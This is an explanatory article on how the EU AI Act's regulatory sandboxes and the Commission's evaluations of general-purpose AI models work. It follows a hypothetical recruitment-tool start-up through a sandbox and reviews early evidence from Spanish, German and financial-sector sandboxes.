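# Regulatory sandboxes and government model evaluation under the EU AI Act

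## What the AI Act tests, and who is responsible

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its main provisions take effect in stages up to August 2028. Most of the Act sets duties for companies, but it also gives public authorities two roles in testing. National authorities must set up AI regulatory sandboxes, where firms develop and test new AI systems under supervision. The European Commission may evaluate general-purpose AI models, the large models that underlie chatbots and many other products.

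A sandbox is a voluntary service. *Article 3* of the Act (European Commission online edition) says it "offers providers or prospective providers of AI systems the possibility" to develop and test an innovative system for a limited time, under a plan they agree with the authority. A provider is whoever develops a system or model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A Commission evaluation, by contrast, is compulsory. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission lists access to a model for evaluation among its enforcement powers, alongside fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover and the withdrawal of a model from the market. The Commission can therefore choose which model to examine, while a sandbox authority sees only the firms that apply.

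### Systems and models

The two kinds of test also apply to different things, one to general-purpose AI models and the other to AI systems. Suppose a company trains a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue or answer a piece of writing. The model can translate, summarise, write software and do many other tasks, and nothing in it is specific to hiring. A second firm licenses the model, writes instructions for scoring job applications, adds a screen where recruiters upload CVs, and sells the resulting tool to employers. The language model is a general-purpose AI model, and the recruitment tool built on it is an AI system.

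Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many different systems. Adding an interface usually turns a model into a system. The European Commission therefore counts AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, as systems, because they have an interface as well as, typically, a general-purpose model. The Act has no separate category for agents, and its rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems both apply to them.

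A test of the recruitment tool would check whether it ranks equally qualified men and women alike, how often it misreads a CV, and whether a recruiter can understand why it rejected someone. A test of the language model might check whether it can help a user attack a computer network, and whether its safeguards hold when the user tries to get round them. A good result on one test does not imply a good result on the other. The tool may discriminate because of its scoring instructions, which the model's developer never saw, and a fair tool may run on a model that is dangerous when other people use it.

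One company can owe the duties for both models and systems. Under recital 97 of the Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), a provider that builds its own model into a system and markets that system has also placed the model on the market, so the duties for models continue alongside those for systems. Some duties begin before release, even though the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Providers must notify the Commission when they know that they are developing one of the most advanced models.

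### High-risk systems and systemic risk

The Act defines risk differently for each object it regulates. A high-risk AI system is one whose use can seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights. A system can fall into this category in two ways. The first is through its use in one of the sensitive areas listed in Annex III, which include education, employment, credit and biometric identification. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example. The second is through the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if one of these laws requires an outside body to assess a product, and the system is either that product or a safety component of it.

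A system in an Annex III area is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets certain conditions, but its provider must document that judgement. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation usually known as the AI Omnibus, narrowed what counts as a safety component. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or user assistance no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

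Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document how the system works and run a quality management system. The requirements address faults such as bias, inaccuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. Of the systems in Annex III, only the biometric ones can require assessment before sale by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to check products against the law. The provider of a recruitment tool, for example, checks its own compliance, so a sandbox may well be the only time a public authority looks closely at the tool before employers use it.

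Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI ...". The risk must have a significant effect on the Union market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, through the many products that rely on one model. An unfair recruitment tool can do a great deal of harm without creating a systemic risk in this sense.

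Because the definition is relative, regulators need a practical way to tell which models meet it. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model belongs to the category if technical tools, indicators and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The Commission may do so on its own initiative or after a warning from the scientific panel of independent experts. A model is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it.

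A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. A processor performing a million billion operations per second would take about 317 years to reach 10^25, while ten thousand of them running continuously would take less than twelve days. Only a developer with a great deal of hardware, or the money to rent it, can exceed the threshold. In late 2024, a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

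The figure creates only a presumption. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that a provider whose model is above the threshold may contest the classification. A model below the threshold can still enter the category through a Commission decision or evidence of its capabilities.

The measure is weak because it counts the operations used in training, which indicate a model's capabilities only indirectly. As methods improve, developers can reach a given level of capability with fewer operations, so a dangerous model may stay under the threshold. As hardware gets cheaper, fairly ordinary models will eventually exceed it. Legislators expected this. The recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* describes the number as an initial threshold, which the Commission should adjust as technology changes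 and supplement with benchmarks of capability. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets it at 10^25. Until the Commission amends it, the threshold will stay fixed while the definition of high-impact capabilities changes with the state of the art, which leaves more to be determined through model evaluation.

### The institutions

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Every reference to the AI Office in the Act legally means the Commission. Only the Commission enforces the Act's rules for these models, so national authorities cannot fine a developer for breaking them.

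Competent authorities, usually national ones, apply the Act to AI systems. They include market surveillance authorities, which investigate products on the market, and notifying authorities, which designate and monitor the notified bodies. Competent authorities also set up the sandboxes. The European Data Protection Supervisor is the competent authority for AI systems that the EU's own institutions use.

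National authorities and the Commission coordinate on sandboxes and other matters through the European Artificial Intelligence Board (AI Board). The Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion when judging whether a code of practice covers the duties of model providers. The scientific panel advises the AI Office and can send it a qualified alert, a formal warning that may lead the Commission to classify a model as posing systemic risk. Member states may also call on the panel's experts, and may have to pay for them.

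The European Commission supervises general-purpose models and national authorities supervise AI systems, but Article 75(1) makes exceptions. Under *Article 75*, in the Commission's consolidated text, the AI Office alone supervises an AI system if the same provider developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is based on. The AI Omnibus extended this to providers that belong to the same undertaking, roughly a corporate group. It also gave the Office exclusive supervision of AI systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services.

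The firm selling the recruitment tool licensed its language model from another company, so it answers to a national authority. If the company that trained the model sold an identical tool, the AI Office would supervise it. An employer unrelated to the provider stays under national supervision whichever tool it uses, because the Office can supervise a system's users only when they are also its provider or belong to the same undertaking.

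The European Parliament and Council justified the arrangement by the reach of these systems and by the Commission's existing control over the models inside them. They left several areas with national authorities, mostly where specialised supervisors already exist:

- systems related to products under the Annex I laws;
- systems in critical infrastructure;
- certain systems that law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions provide;
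- systems for the administration of justice.

The AI Office may also open its own sandbox for the systems it supervises, but it is not required to.

Article 75 links national authorities and the AI Office in two ways. First, a national authority that has good reason to suspect an infringement by a provider under the Office's supervision can refer the case to the Office, which must reply within four months whether it will act. Second, a national authority can ask the Office for information. An authority investigating the independent firm's recruitment tool, for example, may find that the answer lies in the language model, which the firm knows little about and the developer will not discuss. Once the authority has made all appropriate efforts to obtain the information it needs, it can ask the Office, which must supply the relevant information within 30 days. How much this helps will depend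 on how much the Office knows about the model.

### The timetable after the AI Omnibus

The European Parliament and the Council signed the AI Omnibus on 8 July 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* records that it entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun to apply. The dates that matter for testing are now as follows, according to that timeline and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

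| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for every member state to have at least one sandbox in operation (before the Omnibus: 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for providers to bring models already on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance |
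| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex III, such as recruitment tools (before the Omnibus: 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex I, such as AI in medical devices (before the Omnibus: 2 August 2027) |

The legislators said they delayed the high-risk duties because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. The legislators did not delay the rules on models or the Commission's powers over those models.

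As a result, the Act's duties for models are already in force, along with the powers to enforce them, while the Annex III duties for AI systems are not. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and mitigate those risks, partly through their own evaluations, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The European Commission calls its "technical compliance dialogues" with these companies the first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. A member state that opens its sandbox on the last permitted day will have four months before the Annex III duties apply. Firms that enter a sandbox earlier will be preparing for requirements that are not yet binding and whose standards may still be missing.

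The legislation thus sets out who may test what, and from when, but gives much less detail on how to test. Article 51, for example, refers to "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" without naming any, and the content of a sandbox plan is left to the firm and the authority to agree within common rules. The Act also does not specify what capacity the work needs. The Omnibus added a provision that the AI Office shall receive "adequate resources", subject to the ordinary budget procedure, but it gives no figure for staff or computing power. The remaining questions are whether sandboxes lead to better or more lawful products, and whether government evaluations find dangers that developers missed and then change what developers do. Europe's own record is too short to answer them, so much of the evidence has to come from older sandboxes in other fields and from the evaluation units that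 Britain and the United States already run.

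## How a regulatory sandbox works, from application to exit report

Articles 57 to 59 of the AI Act set the basic rules for sandboxes, and Article 60 covers tests on real people outside them. Article 58 left the working details to the Commission, which adopted them on 10 November 2026 as Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a page on a Norwegian website about EU law, reproduces the regulation's recitals, in which the Commission explains its rules. Recitals are not binding on their own, but authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles.

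Suppose the firm with the recruitment tool is a start-up with twelve employees and a turnover of €2 million. Its tool, built on a licensed language model, ranks job applicants by their CVs, and a supermarket chain has agreed to be its first customer. Ranking people in this way is profiling, so the start-up cannot use the exception for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, and its tool is classed as high-risk.

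### Applying for a place

Any provider or prospective provider that the Act covers may apply. According to newmoney's *ΕΕ*, a Greek press report on the regulation, applicants must show that their system is not yet on the market, or that they have changed it substantially since its release. Firms from outside the EU must also appoint a representative within it. Providers may apply together with a deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system, so the start-up and the supermarket chain could apply jointly.

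An eligible applicant must still compete for a place, because the authority may admit only as many projects as its staff can handle. Under the recitals, it should consider the legal or practical difficulty the project faces, such as an unclear requirement or the lack of a suitable place to test. It should also consider how much the project would teach regulators about the sector, and whether other firms could use the answers. Public benefit, the maturity of the proposal and the novelty of the system count too. A system may be novel because it uses new technology, puts existing technology to a new use, or complies with the law in a new way.

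CV screening is an old idea, so one more ranking tool would score poorly on novelty. The start-up has a better chance if it brings a legal question whose answer would help the whole sector, such as how a provider should test for ethnic discrimination when applicants do not state their ethnic origin.

These criteria favour projects that raise instructive legal questions, not necessarily the riskiest projects. Authorities may also focus on particular sectors for a time, so a sound application about recruitment could fail in a year devoted to energy and health. They may add their own criteria if these are reasonable and proportionate.

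Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which in EU law have fewer than 250 employees and limited turnover or assets, get priority if they meet the criteria and have a registered office or branch in the Union. They take part free of charge, except that the authority may recover exceptional costs if it warns them in advance. The same charging rules apply to public bodies. Larger companies may have to pay fees, up to the actual cost of the services they receive.

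Under Article 58, the authority must tell applicants its decision within three months. A rejected applicant can appeal decisions on eligibility or selection under the ordinary rules for administrative decisions. It would have the right to see its file, put its case and receive reasons. An appeal may well take longer than a start-up can wait, and it would be hard to win if the authority had no room in the sandbox.

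### The plan and the tests

Before work starts, the start-up and the authority agree on a sandbox plan. The plan describes the project's objectives, conditions, timetable and methods. According to the recitals, it also covers the safeguards against risk and the support the authority will give. The authority should use the AI Board's templates unless the project strictly requires something different. Common templates matter because Article 58 requires member states to recognise participation uniformly and give it the same legal effects across the Union.

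A six-month plan for the CV tool might set three tasks: to measure whether the tool disadvantages women, to measure how often it misreads a CV, and to find out whether recruiters understand its explanations. Article 58 lets the authority set a period that suits the project's complexity and extend it later.

Much of what the authority provides is legal advice. In *AI regulatory sandboxes*, the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's federal regulator for networks such as telecommunications and energy, describes a service in which authorities help businesses work through new and complex legal questions before they release a product. A sandbox may be physical, digital or both. Few network regulators own a laboratory for testing AI, so the recitals encourage authorities to draw on EU-funded testing facilities, the supercomputing centres known as AI Factories, and other outside bodies. How much technical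 testing a participant gets will depend heavily on those arrangements.

Suppose the start-up runs the tool on 1,000 past applications, from 600 men and 400 women. The tool shortlists 120 of the men (20%) and 56 of the women (14%). If the tool treated the two groups alike, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in seventy. The two groups may differ in experience, so the gap alone does not prove discrimination. The start-up therefore changes one detail at a time in otherwise identical CVs and finds that the tool marks people down for career breaks, which women take more often. It rewrites the scoring instructions and reruns the tool on the original applications. The tool now shortlists 19% of the men and 18% of the women.

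Here the authority tells the provider whether the method is good enough and what else the law requires. The Act gives no figure for an acceptable gap. A sandbox participant can ask how the regulator would judge the remaining percentage point, which a provider working alone would have to guess. The answer is most valuable when the technical standards are late, as they are now, but without them the authority has little to base it on.

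### Personal data

The start-up needs real CVs for such a test, which are personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that collected data for one purpose may use them for another only if the new purpose is compatible with the old one, the people concerned consent, or a law permits it. Article 59 of the AI Act permits such reuse, but only inside a sandbox and only for certain systems.

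The system must serve a substantial public interest in one of the fields that Article 59 lists: public safety and health, the environment, sustainable energy, transport and critical infrastructure, or public administration and services. The developer must need the data to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and anonymised or synthetic data must not be enough to meet them. The developer must keep the data in a separate, protected environment, log their use and delete them when the project ends. It may not share data created in the sandbox with anyone outside, and the processing must not lead to decisions about the people concerned.

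A hospital's tool for detecting cancer could satisfy these conditions, but the start-up's tool cannot, because choosing supermarket staff is not among the listed fields. A similar tool for a public employment service might fit under public services, though the developer would still have to show a substantial public interest. For its own tests, the start-up needs an ordinary legal ground under the GDPR. It might ask past applicants for consent or use invented CVs. A separate rule in the Act allows providers to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

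When a project involves personal data, Article 57 requires the sandbox authority to bring in the data protection authority. The European Data Protection Supervisor formally commented on the draft implementing regulation on 6 March 2026, eight months before the final text (EDPS, 2026). The adopted recitals give data protection authorities a supervisory role over any personal data that participants use to develop, train or test a system. Other authorities, such as those that protect fundamental rights, should join when a project touches their field. The CV tool could therefore involve three authorities, which slows the work but also affects the start-up's exposure to fines.

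### Testing on real applicants

Old CVs cannot show how the tool will perform in use. The start-up needs a test in real-world conditions, meaning a temporary trial of the system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. It can run the trial inside the sandbox, or outside it under Article 60. In either case, it must obtain informed consent from participants, who may withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Qualified staff must oversee the trial and be able to reverse or disregard the system's recommendations.

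| | Inside a sandbox | Outside a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The authority agrees terms and safeguards with the participant | The market surveillance authority approves a testing plan; silence for 30 days counts as approval, unless national law excludes this |
| Duration | The authority may waive the six-month limit | Six months, which the provider can extend once by six more after notifying the authority |
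| Advice and exit report | Yes | No |
| Protection from fines under the Act | Yes, on conditions | No |
| Liability for damage | The provider remains liable | The provider remains liable |

The supermarket chain could begin with a silent trial. The tool ranks incoming applications, but recruiters make their decisions without seeing the ranking, and the start-up compares the two afterwards. No applicant loses a job because of the tool. Testing whether recruiters would trust the ranking too much requires a second stage in which they see it. An applicant can then miss out on an interview because of an error that the recruiters don't catch in time.

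The Act requires people to consent freely, which is particularly difficult to ensure in recruitment because job applicants may fear that refusing will count against them. Someone outside the hiring team could collect consent so that recruiters never learn who refused. The sandbox authority can make this a condition of the trial.

The Omnibus widened Article 60, which governs real-world testing outside a sandbox and originally covered only Annex III systems. According to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions for providers*, since 2 August 2026 it has also covered high-risk systems under Section A of Annex I, which lists laws on products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The rules are stricter for systems under Section B, which covers vehicles and aircraft among other things. The recitals allow real-world tests of these systems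 in a sandbox only to the extent that the relevant product law has incorporated the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

The start-up can therefore test its tool on consenting applicants without waiting for a sandbox to open. But it would not get the authority's advice, the documents issued at the end or the protection from fines.

### Suspension, fines and liability

The authority keeps its powers over participants while they are in the sandbox. If tests reveal a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the participant must reduce it. If no effective remedy exists, Article 57 allows the authority to suspend the tests or end the participation, temporarily or permanently. It must then inform the AI Office, and newmoney reports that it must do so without undue delay and give reasons. If the start-up had failed to close the gap between men and women, the authority could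 have stopped the supermarket trial before recruiters saw any scores.

Under Article 57(12), authorities may not fine the start-up for infringing the AI Act if it keeps to the sandbox plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. It would lose this protection if it ignored advice to leave a certain group of applicants out of the trial.

Fines under another law are excluded only if the authority responsible for that law took an active part in supervising the system and gave guidance on compliance. If the data protection authority did not do both, the start-up can still receive a fine under the GDPR for something it did in the sandbox.

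For a small firm, that second condition may matter more than the first. The AI Act caps fines for breaches of the high-risk duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is lower for SMEs. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could therefore pay at most €60,000. GDPR fines can reach €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher, with no lower cap for small companies. Regulators must keep these fines proportionate, and a start-up would never face the full amount. Its legal exposure is still much greater under data protection law, so it should ask at the outset whether the data protection authority will take part.

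The protection also covers little until the duties for recruitment tools begin in December 2027, but the Act's prohibitions already apply. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that they include recognising emotions in the workplace, with limited exceptions, and that breaches can lead to fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. If the start-up proposed to read candidates' emotions from video interviews, the authority should keep that feature out of the plan.

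Participants also remain liable for any damage their experiments cause to other people. Suppose a qualified woman loses an interview in the second stage of the trial because of a flaw in the ranking. She can bring a claim under ordinary discrimination or damages law, and the sandbox is no defence. Depending on national law, she might sue the supermarket chain, which could then try to recover its loss from the start-up. The protection in Article 57(12) covers only administrative fines, so authorities can still order corrections or keep the tool off the market.

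### Leaving the sandbox

If the start-up asks, the authority gives it written proof of the activities it completed successfully. The authority must also write an exit report describing the activities, their results and what the participants learned. For the CV tool, the report would record the original gap, the penalty for career breaks, the correction, the second measurement and the authority's view of the method.

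Neither document is an approval. Under the recitals, leaving a sandbox creates no presumption of conformity, which means that authorities treat a product as compliant unless evidence shows otherwise. Providers can obtain that presumption by following a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Commission has published the reference to the first such standard for the Act, EN 18286:2026 on quality management. A provider that applies it gains a presumption of conformity only with Article 17, the Act's article on quality management.

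There are good reasons to withhold the presumption from sandbox participants. A sandbox project examines only the questions in its plan, and the start-up's plan omitted cybersecurity and much of the required documentation. The tests also took place before release, so if the start-up later switches to a newer language model, the gap between men and women may no longer match the one in the exit report. If the report counted as approval, an authority would also find it hard to act later against a product it had helped to shape.

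The exit report can still shorten conformity assessment, the procedure for showing, before sale, that a high-risk system meets the requirements. Article 57, as reproduced by Prighter, requires market surveillance authorities and notified bodies to take both documents "positively into account" so as to speed up the assessment "to a reasonable extent". If a biometric system needs a notified body, its maker could submit the sandbox results, and the body might not have to repeat the same tests. The law sets no deadline and no minimum reduction, so the time saved depends on the body's judgement.

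The start-up benefits less, because no outside body has to assess its tool. The start-up can include the test results in its technical documentation and show them to a market surveillance authority if it later investigates. Customers may value the report, though some could mistake it for official approval.

How useful the sandbox is also depends on when the start-up releases its tool. Legal 500 says that a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin to apply comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the start-up sells its tool in the autumn of 2027, it may escape the high-risk duties until its next major redesign, and would have little use for an exit report in conformity assessment before then. A start-up in a hurry might therefore skip the sandbox, though one that expects to keep redesigning its product has more reason to take part.

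According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, the Commission and the AI Board may see an exit report only if the provider agrees, and other firms can read it only if the provider and the authority both explicitly agree to publish it. The start-up might agree to publish a success, but a firm whose system failed has good reason to refuse, even though its report could be more useful to others. Published exit reports are therefore likely to lean towards projects that went well. Authorities must also report annually on their sandboxes, and these reports can share general lessons without naming a company.

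### Can a frontier model enter a sandbox?

A frontier model cannot enter a sandbox on its own, because Article 57 opens sandboxes to innovative AI systems and a model without an interface is not yet a system. A product that contains the model, such as a chatbot or an agent that books travel, can enter. If an independent firm builds the product, a national sandbox is the obvious place for it, and any tests there will examine the model only through the product.

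If the model's developer also builds the product, the AI Office supervises that product under Article 75(1). The Omnibus added Article 57(3a), which allows the Office to open a Union-level sandbox for such products. When the Commission proposed the change in November 2025, it expected to run this sandbox from 2028, according to the law firm CMS. The adopted law lets the Office decide whether to open one.

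The Union-level sandbox would be open to all the systems that Article 75(1) places under the Office, including those of very large online platforms. The Office would have to work closely with the relevant national authorities and would give priority to SMEs and small mid-caps, which are companies that have outgrown the SME category but are not yet large. Few companies of that size train their own general-purpose models, but a European start-up that trains a modest language model and sells a legal assistant based on it would be a good candidate.

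Suppose instead that a large developer enters a new agent built on its frontier model. The plan might cover whether the agent tells people they are dealing with a machine, and whether users can stop it before it makes a payment. These are sensible checks on a product, but they would not show whether the underlying model can help someone break into a power company's network once its safeguards fail. The Office could propose a test for that, but the developer would have to accept it as part of the plan.

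The Commission can ask that question in a model evaluation without the developer's agreement. It can also examine a model already on the market, whereas a sandbox deals with systems before release. A favorable exit report on the agent would provide little information about systemic risk, because the developer may offer the same model to other companies without the agent's safeguards.

Participation would not exempt the model from examination either, because Article 57 leaves the authorities' supervisory powers intact. But the Office would be advising a company on a product while supervising the model inside it. Staff who had spent months helping to bring the agent to market might be reluctant to find fault with the model, which is an argument for giving the two tasks to different teams.

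### Sandboxes that relax the law

Unlike regulatory sandboxes in many other fields, the AI Act's sandboxes do not give firms temporary relief from a rule. A transport ministry, for instance, might suspend the requirement for a driver so that a company can try out a driverless shuttle on one route. Under the AI Act, an authority may use its discretion to support innovation, but only within the law, and it cannot release the CV start-up from a requirement that applies to it. Protection from fines is not an exemption either, because the infringement remains unlawful and the authority can still order the firm to correct it.

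The Council Recommendation on regulatory sandboxes, which the member states agreed in December 2026, takes the broader approach. It allows temporary exemptions or flexibility from specific legal requirements within a sandbox, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*. It recommends that member states set clear conditions for participation, which could cover eligibility, liability, intellectual property, confidential information and a plan for later bringing the product to market. It also calls for procedures to stop experiments that fail or could cause harm, and it encourages cross-border sandboxes.

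A recommendation does not bind the member states and cannot itself grant exemptions. Each exemption needs a basis in the law it relaxes. A national parliament can allow exceptions to its own transport rules, but it cannot waive the AI Act, which is an EU regulation. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, reads the Commission's September proposal for the recommendation as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up, beyond administrative coordination. If a rule can be lifted for a year without harm, that is an argument for repealing it.

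The two kinds of sandbox can coexist, since the recitals of the implementing regulation leave room for sandboxes under other laws. Suppose a national law required a human recruiter to read every application in full, and parliament had allowed exceptions for experiments. The start-up could get an exemption from that law and test its tool in an AI Act sandbox at the same time. The exemption would let the supermarket chain rely on the tool's shortlist during the trial. The start-up would still need the applicants' consent under the AI Act, and a recruiter would still have to be able to overrule the ranking.

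## What is known about whether sandboxes work

In May 2026, when legislators provisionally agreed to postpone the deadline for setting up sandboxes by a year, only one of the 27 member states had a working one, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). Others may have opened since, but they would have had little time to complete projects.

An older but fuller count by country comes from *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025), which sorted the member states based on what authorities and legal practitioners had made public by June 2025.

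| Stage in June 2025 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Sandbox running | Spain |
| Preparations under way | Croatia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland |
| Intentions declared | Czechia, Hungary, Luxembourg, Netherlands |
| No detailed public plans | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Denmark, Estonia, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Malta, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |

The table omits Greece, so its groups add up to 26. The European Parliament's research service still relied on this count, which it dated to August 2025, in its April 2026 note *AI regulatory sandboxes*.

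Public announcements are an imperfect guide to progress. Germany is in the last row, but its authorities started a pilot in May 2025, and a draft law that September named the Bundesnetzagentur as the responsible authority. Countries that have declared an intention may still be far from offering a service. The Czech standards agency, which is to set up that country's sandbox, has been surveying organisations about what it should offer and whether they would use it within 24 months, according to Computertrends' *Ovlivněte podobu regulatorního AI sandboxu v Česku*. Even Spain's place in the first row depends on what counts as a sandbox. Ahern warned that early sandboxes might count only as pilots once the Commission settled its rules. The Commission did so 19 months after Spain's sandbox began testing.

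Experience with sandboxes may explain some of the differences. Eight of the ten countries in the first three rows had already run a sandbox for financial technology. Ahern counts eight of the sixteen countries in the last row as having done so, although her lists are inconsistent about Estonia and Sweden. With so few countries, chance could easily produce such a gap.

### The Spanish and German pilots

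Spain placed its sandbox within AESIA, its new AI supervisory agency, and involved the national authorities for data protection and for medicines and medical devices. The first call for applications ran from late December 2024 to 30 January 2025. Spain received 44 applications for high-risk systems and selected 12. Testing began on 3 April. The degree of innovation or technical complexity counted for 20% of an applicant's score.

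The organisers wanted a variety of systems so that regulators would learn about many sectors at once. Two concern employment. One checks candidates' applications against job requirements, much as the start-up's tool does, and the other matches freelancers with projects. Two more are biometric, for age verification and facial recognition. The cohort also includes a credit-scoring tool, a system that transcribes emergency calls, an early-warning system for incidents in crowds, and one that protects data flows in electricity distribution. The remaining projects involve machinery and health products, including an automated telephone service for monitoring patients.

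The sandbox was meant to help participants produce the technical guides that the Act requires. AESIA used the experience to write compliance guidelines, which it published in December 2025, eight months after testing began. Firms outside the sandbox can also use them, including the 32 of 44 applicants that did not get a place. The guidelines are evidence that AESIA learned something it could pass on, but they cannot show whether the twelve systems became more accurate or less discriminatory, or reached the market sooner than they would have otherwise. An overall effect is also hard to measure because the systems are so different. For example, an error rate in facial recognition is hard to compare with one in credit scoring.

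The German pilot was smaller, and its organisers described it in more detail. The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal data protection commissioner and the Hessian ministry for digitalisation simulated a sandbox over seven months in 2025 and spent about five of those months working on the cases. Two medical-device companies agreed to take part. The pilot included no technical testing because both products were at an early stage and neither company had test data it could lawfully use, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project*.

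The authorities gave the companies legal guidance on how the AI Act, the EU's Medical Device Regulation and the GDPR apply to the same product, and on which authority is responsible for what. Each company received an exit report with recommendations and a roadmap. The Bundesnetzagentur also published a document setting out the high-risk requirements for AI-based medical devices, so other manufacturers can use some of the results.

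The authorities learned mostly about running a sandbox. They concluded that they should check for usable test data before admitting a project, and that a product should be advanced enough to test but still open to change. They also found that companies worry a great deal about confidentiality, so the parties should agree on precise terms, in writing if necessary, before sharing any secrets. Companies often expected more than guidance, so authorities should explain at the start that they do not act as legal counsel. The pilot did not resolve how lessons from a single case should reach lawmakers, or how an authority can use what it learned from one company to advise a competitor without distorting the market.

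The final report describes the simulation as fruitful in all its dimensions. This is partly a self-assessment, because the organisers issued the report together with ZEVEDI, a research network that prepared it and receives support from the Hessian ministry. The practical findings are credible, partly because several are unflattering, but the pilot did not measure benefits. When the pilot ended, Bundesnetzagentur's *Trilateral pilot project for AI regulatory sandbox simulation successfully concluded* (2026) predicted that exit reports "may significantly speed up the conformity assessment process". The pilot could not test this prediction because neither product was close to conformity assessment.

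The EU-funded EUSAiR project invited companies to test their systems against the Act in real or simulated environments. Its pilots began in October 2025. EUSAiR gave April 2026 as their end date, while the Bundesnetzagentur gave June. The pilots had room for 90 use cases, compared with 14 in the Spanish and German pilots together, so they could support comparisons that the smaller pilots could not.

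### Evidence from financial sandboxes

The best-known quantitative evidence comes from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which opened the first regulatory sandbox for financial technology in 2016. The Regulatory Review describes a major study in which participants raised significantly more capital after entering the sandbox than comparable firms that did not take part. Ahern cites Cornelli and colleagues (2024), on the UK, and Goo and Heo (2020) for a positive correlation between introducing a sandbox and venture investment in financial technology. This market-wide correlation is weaker evidence than the comparison between firms, because governments may well open sandboxes where the industry is already growing.

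Sandbox firms are hard to compare with other firms because the regulator does not admit them at random. Suppose two payment companies have the same age, size and past funding, but one has founders who have dealt with regulators before. That company is more likely to apply and be admitted, and investors would probably have preferred it even without the sandbox. A researcher who matches firms on age, size and funding would mistake the founders' advantage for an effect of the sandbox. Unsuccessful applicants would make a better comparison group than firms that never applied, since they also wanted to join, but the regulator turned them down for reasons that may also put off investors.

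Admission might also redirect investment without increasing it. If an investor moves £1 million from a comparison firm to a participant because the sandbox looks like a mark of quality, the gap between the two grows by £2 million while total investment stays the same. This would benefit the participant but not the industry. A 2020 World Bank review, which Ahern cites, found mixed reports from policymakers on whether sandboxes had increased competition. It also noted that sandboxes take a lot of staff time to help a few firms, whereas simpler advice services can help many more.

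Even a sound estimate of how well sandboxes work in British finance would be a poor guide to how well they will work under the AI Act. Financial firms commonly need a regulator's permission to operate, so early contact with that regulator removes a large uncertainty for investors. The maker of a recruitment tool needs no such permission because it assesses its own compliance. Some financial regulators also relax rules for participants case by case, which an AI Act sandbox cannot do. Regulators created financial sandboxes because existing rules fitted new products badly, whereas AI Act sandboxes mainly help firms interpret a new law written for AI.

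Capital raised is also too narrow an outcome. It helps in judging whether sandboxes meet the Act's aim of supporting innovation, but provides almost no evidence on whether they protect health, safety and fundamental rights, which the Act also aims to do. For example, a recruitment tool could attract more investment after a sandbox project and still reject women unfairly.

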